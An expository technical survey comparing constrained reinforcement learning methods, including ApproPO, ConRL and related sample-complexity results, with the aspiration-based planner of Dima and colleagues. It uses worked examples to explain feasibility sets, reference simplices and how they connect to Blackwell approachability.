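The policy "walk, then toss a coin between one pack and two" also yields 4.5 apples in expectation, but never fewer than three. Both policies solve the feasibility problem, which depends only on the expected total. ApproPO tends to produce the more extreme kind of solution because its learner maximizes in every round.

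### The three oracles

Miryoosefi and colleagues assume that the algorithm can call three subroutines, or oracles.

- The best-response oracle is the reinforcement learner. For any λ, it returns a policy whose expected reward is within ε₀ of the best possible.
- The estimation oracle returns a vector within ε₁ of a policy's true long-term measurement.
- The projection oracle finds the point of C nearest to a given point.

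The algorithm needs to project onto Λ, which takes little more work than projecting onto C. Subtracting a point's projection onto C from the point itself gives its projection onto the polar cone, and scaling the result down to length 1 if it is longer gives the projection onto Λ.

For a bounded convex set C that is not a cone, Miryoosefi and colleagues use the lifting of Abernethy and colleagues but fix the extra coordinate at a constant κ instead of 1. A large κ reduces the gap between the true distance to C and the distance after lifting. If κ is five times the greatest distance from the origin to a point of C, the true distance exceeds the lifted one by at most 2 percent. However, a larger κ also increases the regret bound, as in Shimkin's variant.

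### The rate and the remaining error

Let v be the smallest distance to C that any mixture can achieve, and let B bound the length of a single measurement. For a cone, the mixture μ̄ that ApproPO returns satisfies

dist(z̄(μ̄), C) ≤ v + (B/(1−γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

The proof follows the argument for approachability through no-regret learning, which bounds the distance by the average of λ_t·ẑ_t plus Regret_T/T. Using estimates instead of the true measurements adds at most ε₁.

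We still need to bound λ_t·ẑ_t. The best mixture's expected measurement is at distance v from C, so its inner product with every λ in Λ is at most v. The learner's policy does at most ε₀ worse than the best mixture, and estimating its measurement adds at most ε₁. Hence λ_t·ẑ_t is at most v + ε₀ + ε₁ in every round, and adding this to the earlier terms gives the bound.

(The published proof takes the diameter of Λ to be at most 1, although it is 2 in the apple example. The stated constant is still correct if λ starts at 0, because no point of Λ is more than 1 away from there.)

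Only the term with √T shrinks as training continues. If the learner falls 0.05 short of the best reward in every round, the mixture may stay 0.05 from the target however long training runs. The √T term can also shrink slowly. With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is about 100/√T, so reducing it to 0.1 takes a million rounds, each of which requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. In practice, Miryoosefi and colleagues stop when the running average of the estimates is close enough to C.

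### Stopping at a good enough policy

When the learner only needs its expected measurements to lie in C, it does not have to find the best policy for each λ. Any mixture μ that solves the feasibility problem has λ·z̄(μ) ≤ 0 for every λ in Λ, so the mixture, and therefore at least one of its policies, earns a reward of at least 0. Miryoosefi and colleagues therefore allow a weaker positive-response oracle, which returns any policy with a reward of at least −ε₀ whenever a reward of 0 is possible. The same bound holds with v = 0, unless the algorithm reports that the problem is infeasible.

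In the second round of the apple example, buying one pack earns a reward of 0.25, so the learner could choose that instead of staying at home. The next λ would be 0 again. If the learner kept alternating between two packs and one, the mixture would yield six or three apples with equal probability. The weaker oracle thus allows a less extreme mixture but does not guarantee one.

The learner can track its average reward over the last n episodes and stop when the average reaches the required level. The same episodes supply the estimate ẑ_t. If the average stays too low for too long, the algorithm labels the problem "empirically infeasible", which may be wrong if the learner was just slow.

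ApproPO also keeps a cache of past policies with their estimated measurements. For a new λ, multiplying it by each policy's estimated measurements shows whether an old policy already earns enough reward. If none does, training starts from the best of them. The cache also helps when a designer wants to maximize one measurement subject to limits on the others. ApproPO can do this by requiring that measurement to reach some level and adjusting the level by binary search after each attempt. Every attempt measures the same quantities, so the old policies remain useful.

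### The rover experiment

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO on a small grid world in which a Mars rover must travel from the top left to the bottom right without hitting a rock. An episode ends at the goal, at a rock or after 300 steps. With probability 0.05, a random action replaces the one the rover chose. Each step slightly reduces the reward, so the reward reflects the distance travelled.

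The target set had two or three requirements:

- a discounted probability of hitting a rock of at most 0.2
- a reward of at least −0.17
- in one variant, a distance of at most 0.12 between the rover's visit frequencies and a uniform distribution over the rock-free cells in the upper-right triangle of the grid.

The diversity requirement increases the number of entries in λ from 2 to 66. It is a single convex constraint on all the cells jointly, so separate limits on each cell cannot express it.

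The comparison method was reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor published in 2019. RCPO also keeps a vector of weights and derives a scalar reward from it, but it maximizes reward subject to a separate limit on each cost. Both methods used the same actor-critic learner and settings, and Miryoosefi and colleagues tuned the outer learning rate of each.

Over 25 runs, both variants of ApproPO met the safety limit and earned about as much reward as RCPO after around 8,000 steps in the environment. With the diversity requirement, the rover also spread its visits more evenly, which RCPO could not enforce. Each published map of these visits comes from a single run at 12,000 steps.

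The reward threshold of −0.17 was slightly below RCPO's final reward. The experiment therefore shows that ApproPO can reach a reward already known to be possible, but does not test how well ApproPO would find the best reward on its own. Miryoosefi and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

### Learning from fewer episodes

ApproPO leaves exploration to the learner it calls. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) builds exploration into its algorithm, ConRL, which estimates a model from past episodes and plans with optimistic values for actions it has rarely tried. When the constraints are simple limits on resource use, ConRL overestimates the rewards of these actions and underestimates their resource use. With a general convex constraint, a higher measurement may be good or bad, so the planner picks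 the most favourable value within a confidence range.

Brantley and colleagues compared ConRL with ApproPO and RCPO on a version of the rover task with 30-step episodes and on Box, a task in which the agent pushes a box to a goal while keeping it out of corners. Over ten runs, ConRL needed far fewer episodes than either and had much lower total costs while learning. But both tasks had only a simple upper limit on cost, because they knew of no benchmark for general convex constraints. They also warn that an agent that explores without earlier data will sometimes violate its constraints in order to learn.

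ConRL solves a large convex program in every episode, with a variable for each combination of state, action and step. Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*. For each direction λ, their agent plans with a single score, again using optimistic estimates, and plays one episode. It then updates its estimates of the transition probabilities and chooses the next direction by Blackwell's projection or Shimkin's support-function rule.

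Their method also works against an opponent who influences both payoffs and transitions. It needs no recurrence assumption because every episode has a fixed length and begins in the same state. Its guarantee covers the average of the actual episode totals during learning, so it is closer to Blackwell's guarantee than ApproPO's is. If the target cannot be reached, the method adapts as Perchet's extension of Blackwell's strategy does.

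*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) separates exploration from steering the measurements toward the target set. The agent first explores without using the measurements, collecting enough data to plan well for any λ. It then plays the same game as ApproPO, but uses a planner instead of the learner and runs one real episode per round to estimate each policy's measurement. Since the exploration does not depend on the target set, the agent could reuse the data for another set. However, the agent ignores its constraints while exploring.

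The table gives the number of episodes these methods need to get within ε of the smallest possible distance, leaving out constants and logarithms. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and d the number of measurements. The methods with bounds assume finitely many states, except in the bottom row.

| Method | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| ApproPO | No polynomial guarantee |
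| Brantley and colleagues | d²H⁵S²A/ε² |
| Miryoosefi and Jin | min(d, S)·H⁴SA/ε² |
| Yu and colleagues, without an opponent | min(d, S)·H³SA/ε² |
| Miryoosefi and Jin, linear model with k features | k³H⁶/ε² |

Brantley and colleagues corrected the factor to H⁵ after publication. Both later papers list H³ in their comparisons, which makes ConRL's guarantee look better than it is by a factor of H², or 900 for 30-step episodes.

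Yu and colleagues' bound is the strongest of those for finitely many states. If d is at most S, the bound is optimal in S, A and H up to logarithmic factors, but it may exceed the true requirement by a factor of d. In the linear model in the last row, payoffs and transition probabilities are linear functions of k known features, so the number of states can be infinite.

Part of the dependence on d comes from using Euclidean distance. An agent that exceeds each of a hundred limits by 0.1 is at Euclidean distance 1 from the target, although its largest violation is only 0.1. *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (2023) measures the largest violation instead, which removes a factor of √d from the regret. This measure suits lists of separate limits better than targets such as the rover's diversity requirement.

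### From a mixture to a single policy

An agent that uses a mixture of T policies must store all of them. If the MDP has finitely many states, a single policy can replace the mixture. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair. Expected totals are linear in this measure, so averaging the occupancy measures of the T policies gives a measure with the same expected total as the mixture. A single policy has this averaged measure if it chooses each action in proportion to the action's share of the measure in the current state. Grontas and colleagues point out that no such simple method exists for neural networks, because averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour.

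The agent also can't keep only the final λ and discard the policies. In the apple example, the fourth update brings λ back to 0, where every policy earns the same reward. Grontas and colleagues get a single final policy for convex constraints by alternating between solving the MDP with a penalty for moving far from a reference point and projecting onto the constraint set. They use the remaining difference between the two results to adjust the reference point for the next round. If no policy satisfies the constraints, their algorithm detects this and finds a policy that violates them as little as possible. The algorithm requires known transition probabilities.

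*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) and *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) also aim for a final policy that needs no averaging. The second adds a reward for randomness so that each weight vector has only one best policy, which removes ties such as the one at λ = 0. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) proves that a deterministic policy can meet a limit on risk, while earlier proofs covered only mixtures or averages over training. But deterministic policies cannot meet every convex target. In the market example, they yield 0, 2, 3, 4 or 6 apples in expectation, so none of them meets a target of exactly 4.5.

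*Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers another way to avoid extreme policies, by bounding regret for convex functions of the agent's state-action distribution when the transition probabilities are unknown. The distance from a policy's expected total to a convex set is a convex function of that distribution, so low regret means that the individual policies' distances from the target are small on average. ApproPO only ensures that the mean of the policies is close to the target. The four policies in the apple example average out to the target, but their own distances from it average 2.25 apples. The drawback of the stronger guarantee is that the regret bound grows with the cube of the episode length and the 3/2 power of the number of states.

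Most of these guarantees allow a small violation. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025), whose algorithm still returns a mixture, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) call this relaxed feasibility. Both also treat strict feasibility, where the final policy must not exceed the limit at all. To guarantee this for a cost limit b, the agent plans for a lower limit b − Δ, so that the margin Δ absorbs its errors. This requires some policy that can stay below b by a margin, which a target of exactly 4.5 apples does not allow.

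Even strict feasibility constrains only the expected total from the start of the episode. Once the agent in the apple example has drawn the policy of staying at home, it can expect no apples. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead limits the expected future cost from every state the agent reaches. The policy keeps track of a target vector as well as the history of the episode. At each step, the immediate payoff plus the discounted average of the next target vectors must equal the current target vector.

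This ensures that the policy's expected value from any point onward equals the vector it carries there. The discrepancy at one step equals γ times the expected discrepancy at the next. Since discrepancies are bounded and γ is less than 1, applying this repeatedly shows that the discrepancy is zero.

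## Planning with convex aspiration sets

Dima and colleagues' planner also carries a target through the episode, but its target is a set of vectors rather than a single vector. It starts with the aspiration set 𝓔₀ and computes a new set for every action it takes and every state it reaches. Each set contains acceptable values for the expected total over the rest of the episode. Dima and colleagues published the algorithm in 2024 and corrected it in February 2025.

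### Feasibility sets

The planner must not aim for something it cannot reach. The feasibility set 𝒱(s) contains every expected total that some policy can produce from state s onwards. The set 𝒬(s, a) contains the expected totals that are still possible once the agent takes action a in state s, including the changes that a itself brings. In a final state nothing more can happen, so 𝒱(s) contains only the zero vector. The other sets follow by working backwards:

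𝒬(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·(f(s, a, s′) + 𝒱(s′)), summed over the next states s′,

𝒱(s) = the convex hull of the sets 𝒬(s, a) for all actions a.

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and adding two sets means adding every point of one to every point of the other. The convex hull appears because the agent can randomize between actions.

In the market example, an agent at the market can reach any expected total of (apples, euros) on the line segment from (3, 3) to (6, 6). For transport, the feasibility set is the segment from (2, 3.50) to (4, 5.50), because the agent pays the fare and may arrive too late. With walking and staying at home also available, the feasibility set at home is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (6, 6), (4, 5.50) and (2, 3.50).

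In larger tasks, these sets can have too many corners to list. For example, if an agent makes 20 choices and each adds 0 or 1 to a different metric, the feasibility set is a 20-dimensional cube with over a million corners.

### Conditions on the aspirations

Let 𝓔_s be the aspiration for a state and 𝓔_a the aspiration for an action taken there. The planner has to satisfy three conditions.

- Every aspiration is feasible, so 𝓔_s is a nonempty part of 𝒱(s) and 𝓔_a is a nonempty part of 𝒬(s, a).
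- If the agent takes each action a with probability p_a, then Σ p_a𝓔_a lies inside 𝓔_s.
- For the action that the agent takes, Σ P(s′ | s, a)·(f(s, a, s′) + 𝓔_{s′}) lies inside 𝓔_a.

These conditions guarantee that the expected total of the episode lies in the initial aspiration. The proof works backward from the final states, where the only feasible aspiration is the zero vector, which is also the true remaining total. If the expected total from every possible next state lies in that state's aspiration, then the expected total after action a lies in 𝓔_a by the third condition, and the expected total from s lies in 𝓔_s by the second. Repeating this step extends the result back to the first state.

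The guarantee assumes that the planner's model has the right transition probabilities.

### Reference simplices

The planner uses simplices to avoid computing the full feasibility sets. A simplex is the convex hull of d+1 points in d dimensions, such as a triangle in the plane. The planner picks d+1 reference policies π₁, …, π_{d+1} and evaluates each in every state. The reference simplex 𝒱^R(s) is the convex hull of the policies' expected totals V^{π_i}(s). The simplex 𝒬^R(s, a) for an action a is the convex hull of the values Q^{π_i}(s, a), the expected totals if the agent takes a and then follows π_i. Every point in these simplices is feasible, because the agent could draw one of the reference policies at random and follow it to the end.

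By Carathéodory's theorem, any point of a convex polytope in d dimensions is a mixture of at most d+1 of its corners. But *Lectures on optimization* (2026) points out that the same d+1 corners work for every point only if the polytope has no other corners. One reference simplex therefore usually misses part of the feasibility set. In the market example, the reference policies might be to stay at home, to walk and buy two packs, and to take transport and buy one. Their triangle covers three quarters of the quadrilateral and leaves out the policy of taking transport and buying two packs. In a three-dimensional cube, a simplex can cover at most a third of the volume.

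The planner thus gives up some options, and may be unable to use a feasible aspiration set that does not intersect the simplex. The choice of reference policies therefore has to depend on the aspiration.

### Choosing an action

Suppose the agent is in state s with aspiration 𝓔, and that the centre x of 𝓔, meaning the average of its corners, lies in 𝒱^R(s). (If it does not at the start of the episode, the planner can replace 𝓔₀ with a smaller set around a suitable point.) The agent then proceeds as follows.

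1. For each reference policy π_i, find the actions whose simplex meets the line segment from x to V^{π_i}(s). There is always at least one, since the action that π_i itself would take qualifies.
2. Pick one candidate action from each of these lists, and one free candidate a₀ from all the actions available.
3. For each candidate from a list, shift a copy of 𝓔 towards V^{π_i}(s), and shrink it by as little as possible so that it fits into the candidate's simplex. For a₀, shift it towards the centre of the simplex of a₀ instead. Use the shortest shift that works. The result is the candidate's action-aspiration 𝓔_{a_i}.
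4. Solve a linear program for probabilities p₀, …, p_{d+1} that keep Σ p_i𝓔_{a_i} inside 𝓔 and make p₀ as large as possible.
5. Draw a candidate with these probabilities, carry it out and remember its action-aspiration.

Dima and colleagues suggest using the freedom in the second step for safety, for example by choosing at random or favouring actions that keep the environment predictable, without fully maximizing any such criterion.

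The linear program always has a solution. Since x lies in the reference simplex, it is a weighted average of the points V^{π_i}(s) with some weights q_i, and therefore

Σ q_i(V^{π_i}(s) − x) = 0.

The copy for candidate i has moved by ℓ_i(V^{π_i}(s) − x) for some ℓ_i ≥ 0. If every ℓ_i is positive, probabilities proportional to q_i/ℓ_i make these shifts cancel, so the mixture of the copies lies inside 𝓔. If some ℓ_i is zero, the agent can choose that candidate with probability 1. Either way, there is a solution with p₀ = 0, and the linear program searches for one that gives the free candidate a higher probability.

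### One step with a single metric

With one metric, the reference policies can be the ones that minimize and maximize the expected total, so the simplices are intervals that cover the feasibility sets completely.

Suppose the state's range is [0, 10] and the aspiration is [4, 6]. The agent freely chooses an action with range [0, 3], which is too low on its own. It balances this with a counteracting action with range [5, 10]. At full width, the copy of the aspiration for the free action moves down to [1, 3], and the copy for the counteracting action moves up to [5, 7]. If the free action has probability p, the mixture is

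p·[1, 3] + (1 − p)·[5, 7] = [5 − 4p, 7 − 4p],

which lies inside [4, 6] only if p = 1/4. The candidate on the low side gets probability zero, because it would pull the mixture in the same direction as the free action.

The planner can give the free action a higher probability by shrinking the copies.

| Width kept | Free action | Counteracting action | Mixture | Largest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | [1, 3] | [5, 7] | [4, 6] | 1/4 |
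| Half | [2, 3] | [5, 6] | [4, 5] | 1/3 |
| None | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1/2 |

This is because narrower copies do not have to move as far, and because their mixture is narrower than the aspiration, so the mixture's centre no longer has to be exactly 5. However, narrower copies leave the agent less room in later steps.

Some shrinking may even be necessary for the free action to get a positive probability. Suppose the counteracting action had the range [3, 8]. The aspiration [4, 6] would already fit in that range, so the planner, which uses the shortest shift, would not move the copy. The copy could then not balance the free action, which would get probability zero. At half width, the counteracting copy is [4.5, 5.5] and the free action can have probability 1/5.

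Dima and colleagues therefore let the designer limit the width with a shrinking schedule. In one version, the width is multiplied by at most (1 − 1/n)^{1/d} when n steps remain. Volume scales with the d-th power of width, so in a ten-step episode the volume falls to at most 90 percent of its initial value, then 80 percent, and so on until only a point remains.

A single run on a 5-by-5 grid illustrates this schedule. The agent starts in the middle and has ten steps. At each step it can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Each cell adds a fixed, randomly chosen amount to each of two metrics. The aspiration, a square, shrank smoothly to a point, which was still inside the initial square after adding the amounts already received. Since nothing can be added after the last step, that point is the actual total of the episode. The algorithm guarantees only the expected total, so one run is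 little evidence of how often actual totals end up in the initial set.

### Passing the aspiration to the next state

After the action, the agent sees the next state s′ and needs an aspiration for it. The tracing map ρ links the two simplices. It sends each corner Q^{π_i}(s, a) of the action's simplex to the matching corner V^{π_i}(s′), and treats the points in between proportionally. Each corner of the action's simplex is an average over next states,

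Q^{π_i}(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·(f(s, a, s′) + V^{π_i}(s′)),

so the same holds for every point e in the simplex:

e = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·(f(s, a, s′) + ρ(e)).

An aspiration that consists of a single point can therefore move from action to state without error. For example, suppose the agent is at home, its aspiration is an expected total of exactly 4 apples and EUR 4.50, and its free candidate is transport. After transport, the three reference policies give (2, 3.50), (4, 5.50) and, if the stay-at-home policy would buy one pack at the market, (2, 3.50). Their average, about (2.67, 4.17), becomes the action-aspiration for transport. The linear program then assigns probability 1/3 to transport, 14/27 to walking and 4/27 to staying at home.

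If the agent takes transport and arrives in time, the tracing map gives it a new aspiration of (4, 4). This lies a third of the way from one pack to two, so the agent buys two packs with probability 1/3. If it walks, its aspiration is (6, 6) and it always buys two. The expected total over all these outcomes is (4, 4.50), as required.

Applying the tracing map to every point of a larger aspiration set generally fails when there is more than one metric. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a shop that sells only apples or one that sells only oranges, and the agent can buy up to 12 pieces in either. The action-aspiration requires equal expected numbers of apples and oranges, between one and three of each. The tracing map turns this into two to six apples in the first shop and two to six oranges in the second. An agent that buys two apples in the first shop and six oranges in the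 second would meet both new aspirations, but its expected total would be one apple and three oranges, which violates the original aspiration.

Dima and colleagues avoid this by applying the tracing map only to the centre of the action-aspiration. They place a copy of the action-aspiration around each new centre and shrink it until it fits into 𝒱^R(s′). By the equation above, the new centres average to the old one. The copies have the same shape as the original and are no larger, so their average lies inside it and the third condition holds. In the fruit example, each copy shrinks to a point, and the agent buys four apples or four oranges.

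In the one-metric example, suppose the agent has taken the counteracting action with aspiration [5, 7]. Two next states are equally likely, with ranges [2, 10] and [8, 10], and the action itself adds nothing to the total. The aspiration's centre, 6, is a fifth of the way along the action's range [5, 10], so the new centres are 3.6 and 8.4. In the first state the full copy fits, giving the aspiration [2.6, 4.6]. In the second state it shrinks to [8, 8.8]. Their average, [5.3, 6.7], lies inside [5, 7].

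This rule also changes agents that start as satisficers. Suppose the action-aspiration is [8, 10], which includes the highest value the agent can reach, so the agent only has to achieve at least 8. In the first of the two states, the aspiration becomes [7.4, 9.4], but the maximum there is 10, so the agent can no longer meet its aspiration by maximizing in that state.

### Clipping and the earlier sketch

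The planner can clip a copy that does not fit, keeping only the part inside the simplex, instead of shrinking it. In the second state of the second-to-last example, the copy [7.4, 9.4] would become [8, 9.4] instead of [8, 8.8]. A clipped copy is still part of the shifted set, so the conditions hold, and it is at least as large as a copy shrunk around the original centre.

Clipping has the drawback of changing the set's shape. For a square with opposite corners (0, 0) and (2, 2) and a simplex with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), shrinking leaves a square of area 1, while clipping leaves a pentagon of area 3.5. Each clip can add up to d+1 new faces, and the number of corners can grow very quickly. Dima and colleagues therefore expect clipping to be slower, but they have not worked out by how much.

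An earlier online sketch, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, uses clipping and a rule for the next state that rescales the whole action-aspiration from one simplex to the other, which is the mapping that fails in the fruit example. Each of the sketch's reference policies maximizes a linear combination of the metrics that is chosen independently of the aspiration, so the resulting simplex may not intersect the aspiration. The sketch also has no free candidate, since each candidate must come from the list for one of the simplex's corners.

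### Finding the reference policies

The simplex at the start must contain an acceptable point, so Dima and colleagues first find a point x in both 𝓔₀ and 𝒱(s₀). They then collect policies until x lies in the convex hull of the policies' expected totals.

1. Choose a direction at random.
2. Working backwards from the final states, build a policy that picks, in every state, the action whose expected total lies closest to this direction as seen from x.
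3. Once there are at least d+1 policies, use a linear program to check whether x lies in the convex hull of their expected totals. If it does, the program also returns d+1 policies that suffice, and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, average the unit vectors that point from the expected totals found so far to x, and repeat the second step in this new direction.

In the last step, the planner searches for policies whose results lie on the opposite side of x from those it has already found. Dima and colleagues have not proven a bound on how many policies this search has to try. The second step is a heuristic because it compares the part of the total that remains in a late state with x, which applies to the whole episode.

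They tested the search on random environments with ten steps, two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action, which gives over a million final states. The changes in the metrics were random numbers between 0 and 1, and x was always (5, …, 5). They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from 1 to 8, and the mean number of policies tried was always below 2d+1. With eight metrics, it was below 17, and it cannot be less than 9.

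The search would take 2d+1 tries on average if the policies' expected totals lay in uniformly random directions from x. With one metric, for example, the planner needs one policy with an expected total above x and one with an expected total below it. After the first policy, each further one has an even chance of landing on the other side, so the search takes three tries on average. Dima and colleagues conjecture that the number of tries also grows in proportion to d in other sufficiently well-behaved random environments.

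The evidence comes from a favourable target. Ten steps with an average change of 0.5 give a total of 5 in every metric, so x was probably near the middle of the feasibility set, with policies all around it. A point near the edge has few policies beyond it, and the search may take much longer to find one.

Because the search for reference policies compares angles, measuring money in cents instead of euros can change which policies it finds. The rest of the algorithm, except for some optional safety criteria, gives equivalent results after any such rescaling.

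### Computing time

Dima and colleagues prove bounds for the other parts of the algorithm. Evaluating the reference policies takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. Choosing an action when 𝓔 is a simplex takes time of order d⁴·|A|·L, where d is the number of metrics, |A| is the number of actions and L measures the size of the numbers in the linear programs. Doubling the number of metrics multiplies this bound by 16.

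For other shapes, the bound depends on how many corners and faces 𝓔 has. Dima and colleagues suggest using metrics that are 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise, so that the expected totals are probabilities. A designer could then require a probability of at least α for each desired event and at most β for each undesired one. This aspiration set is a box with 2^d corners. With shrinking, the planner does not need to list them, because all the action-aspirations are scaled copies of the same box and it can check whether a mixture fits by comparing one face at a time.

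Some criteria for choosing actions, such as a low variance of the total, depend on what the agent will do later. The planner must then compute the probability of every action in a state before it draws one. Dima and colleagues first average the action-aspirations in each direction and then solve a single linear program. Solving a separate one for each combination of candidates would require up to |A|^{d+2} programs, or 625 with five actions and two metrics.

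### The comparison with ApproPO

The planner needs a model of its environment, but an agent without one could learn the reference policies and their values by trial and error. Dima and colleagues suggest that this would take on the order of d learning passes if the conjecture is right, while ApproPO appears to need up to the order of 1/ε² for an error of ε. They conclude that their approach might need far fewer passes on average.

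The first figure is a conjecture about the average over random environments, whereas the second comes from a worst-case bound that Miryoosefi and colleagues proved. ApproPO can finish much sooner than its bound guarantees, as in the apple example, and its cache of old policies can save learning passes.

Which figure is smaller also depends on the task. *Revisiting the Approximate Carathéodory Problem via the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm* (2019) discusses a similar trade-off in geometry. A mixture of d+1 corners can match any point of a polytope exactly, while a mixture of about 1/ε² corners can come within ε of it in any dimension. If ε is a fraction of the largest possible long-term measurement, ApproPO needs at most about 100 rounds to reach an error of 0.1 when its learner and estimates are accurate. 2d+1 exceeds 100 when there are 50 or more metrics, and it is 133 for the 66 entries in the rover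 experiment with the diversity requirement. For a few metrics and a small ε, the figure from Dima and colleagues is much smaller than ApproPO's.

However, their count leaves out the search for x. Finding a point that is both acceptable and feasible is close to the problem that ApproPO itself solves, and the experiments on random environments started with x given. A planner that knows the model can find x with a linear program over occupancy measures, but a learner without a model cannot do this directly. A standard reinforcement learner also cannot use the angle rule as its reward, because an angle is not a sum of rewards over steps.

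Learning would not make the result exact either, because learned reference values would have errors, as ApproPO's learner and estimates do, and the planner would pass them on whenever it moved an aspiration to the next state. Dima and colleagues do not analyse how these errors add up, so their suggestion that this approach would take less computation remains a reasonable hypothesis for tasks with few metrics.

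### The SatisfIA project

The algorithm came out of SatisfIA, a project Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in collaboration with AI Safety Camp and other partners. The team consists of about 15 part-time volunteers. *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* describes the work as exploratory and without clear conclusions so far.

Its work on learning has mostly involved a single metric. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* describes a two-month internship project, supervised by Heitzig, that adapted two standard reinforcement learning methods to agents that aim for a given expected gain rather than the highest one. The results were promising but preliminary. Dima and colleagues also report preliminary experiments suggesting that learning the reference values works for one metric, and leave several metrics to future work.

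In the earlier sketch, the project promised longer posts on more complex environments, including tasks with several metrics. None of the five posts listed in its series, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs [Aspiration-based designs]*, is a longer treatment of several metrics. The 2024 paper appears to be the project's most detailed published account of the algorithm.

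## What the theorem contributes to an aspiration planner

The theorem is linked to the planner only indirectly. The 2024 paper by Dima and colleagues that introduced the planner does not cite Blackwell, and only one of its 18 references, the ApproPO paper by Miryoosefi and colleagues, builds on approachability. Dima and colleagues call ApproPO "a similar set-up" to theirs. Miryoosefi and colleagues describe ApproPO's goal as "akin to Blackwell approachability" and say that their main ideas largely follow Abernethy and colleagues. The methods also differ in what they guarantee. ApproPO's guarantee limits the distance to the target set after a given number of training rounds, while the planner guarantees a policy that meets the aspiration after a fixed number of computational steps.

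The theorem may be relevant even though it is not cited, since both Blackwell's task and the planner's concern whether a player can bring a vector into a convex set. The planner's task is a special case of Blackwell's, but most of the theorem is not needed for it.

### Without an opponent, only feasibility remains

We can compare the two tasks by treating a whole episode as one round. The player's action is then a policy for the episode, and the payoff is the expected total V^π(s₀). If the planner knows the MDP and has no opponent, the expected total depends only on the policy.

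In this case, Blackwell's three conditions reduce to one. Because there are no opposing actions to distinguish, satisfiability and the response condition both require a policy whose expected total lies in the aspiration set 𝓔₀, so 𝓔₀ must intersect the feasibility set 𝒱(s₀).

The half-space condition also reduces to this, by a short argument. For a direction u, the smallest half-space that contains 𝓔₀ and extends without limit towards u consists of all points z whose product u·z is at least the minimum of u·e over 𝓔₀. Some policy reaches this half-space exactly when

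max u·v over 𝒱(s₀) ≥ min u·e over 𝓔₀.

If the two sets share a point z, then for every direction u the left side is at least u·z and the right side is at most u·z, so the inequality holds. If they share no point, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a direction u in which every feasible total scores lower than every point of 𝓔₀, so the inequality fails there. An aspiration is therefore feasible exactly when the inequality holds in every direction.

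Mannor and Shimkin give the same inequality for games with states. Its left side is the best score that the player can guarantee in direction u against any opponent. Without an opponent, finding this score is an ordinary planning problem in which the entries of u are the weights on the metrics. Dima and colleagues use the policies that solve these problems to prove that the feasibility set is the convex hull of the expected totals of deterministic memoryless policies. The planner thus relies on some of the same geometry as Blackwell's theorem.

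The planner does not need Blackwell's strategy. Mannor and Shimkin remark that approaching a set is much simpler when there is no adversary and the model is known. In that case, a stationary policy, possibly randomized, can approach any approachable set. They add that an agent with a few ready-made policies only has to estimate the average payoff of each and mix them in the right proportions. The planner's reference simplex applies the same idea to the expected totals of an episode.

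Their remark concerns long-run averages, but a similar fact holds for episodes. Dima and colleagues note that every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected total. The planner therefore does not need to remember its aspirations to meet 𝓔₀, but remembering them lets it choose actions freely along the way and still keep its guarantee.

### A target that passes each metric's test

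Suppose an agent has four steps, and in each it can pick an apple, pick an orange or do nothing. Its feasibility set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4).

Suppose a designer wants the agent to pick between 2.5 and 3 apples and between 2.5 and 3 oranges in expectation. The agent can average 2.5 of either fruit, so the target [2.5, 3] × [2.5, 3] passes the test for each metric separately. It fails in direction (1, 1), which measures the total number of fruit, because the agent can average at most 4 in total and the target requires at least 5.

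Projection finds the direction (1, 1) by connecting the closest points of the two sets, which are (2, 2) in the triangle and (2.5, 2.5) in the target. Checking the metrics one at a time amounts to replacing the triangle with the square [0, 4] × [0, 4], which includes many totals the agent cannot reach.

The target [1, 2] × [1, 2] is feasible. Giving weight 1/4 to the corner (0, 0) and 3/8 to each of the others yields

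¼(0, 0) + ⅜(4, 0) + ⅜(0, 4) = (1.5, 1.5),

the centre of the target. The agent could draw one of the three corner policies with these probabilities at the start. It could also use the same probabilities at every step, doing nothing with probability 1/4 and picking an apple or an orange with probability 3/8 each. The expected total is again (1.5, 1.5), and the agent never has to look at what it has picked so far.

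ApproPO, by Miryoosefi and colleagues, tests directions λ during training. When the target is a cone, each λ defines a half-space λ·z ≤ 0 that contains it. In the version with the weaker oracle, the algorithm reports infeasibility if λ·ẑ exceeds ε₀ + ε₁, where ẑ is the estimated measurement of the policy that the learner found. If the learner and the estimates are as accurate as assumed, no policy can reach that half-space, so a single direction is enough to prove that the target is out of reach.

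### When the model is wrong

How far the expected total can miss the aspiration depends on how wrong the planner's transition probabilities are. Let P be the true probabilities and P̂ the model's, and let V̂^π be the expected total according to the model. The one-step error of an action a in state s is

Δ(s, a) = Σ (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a))·(f(s, a, s′) + V̂^π(s′)), summed over the next states s′.

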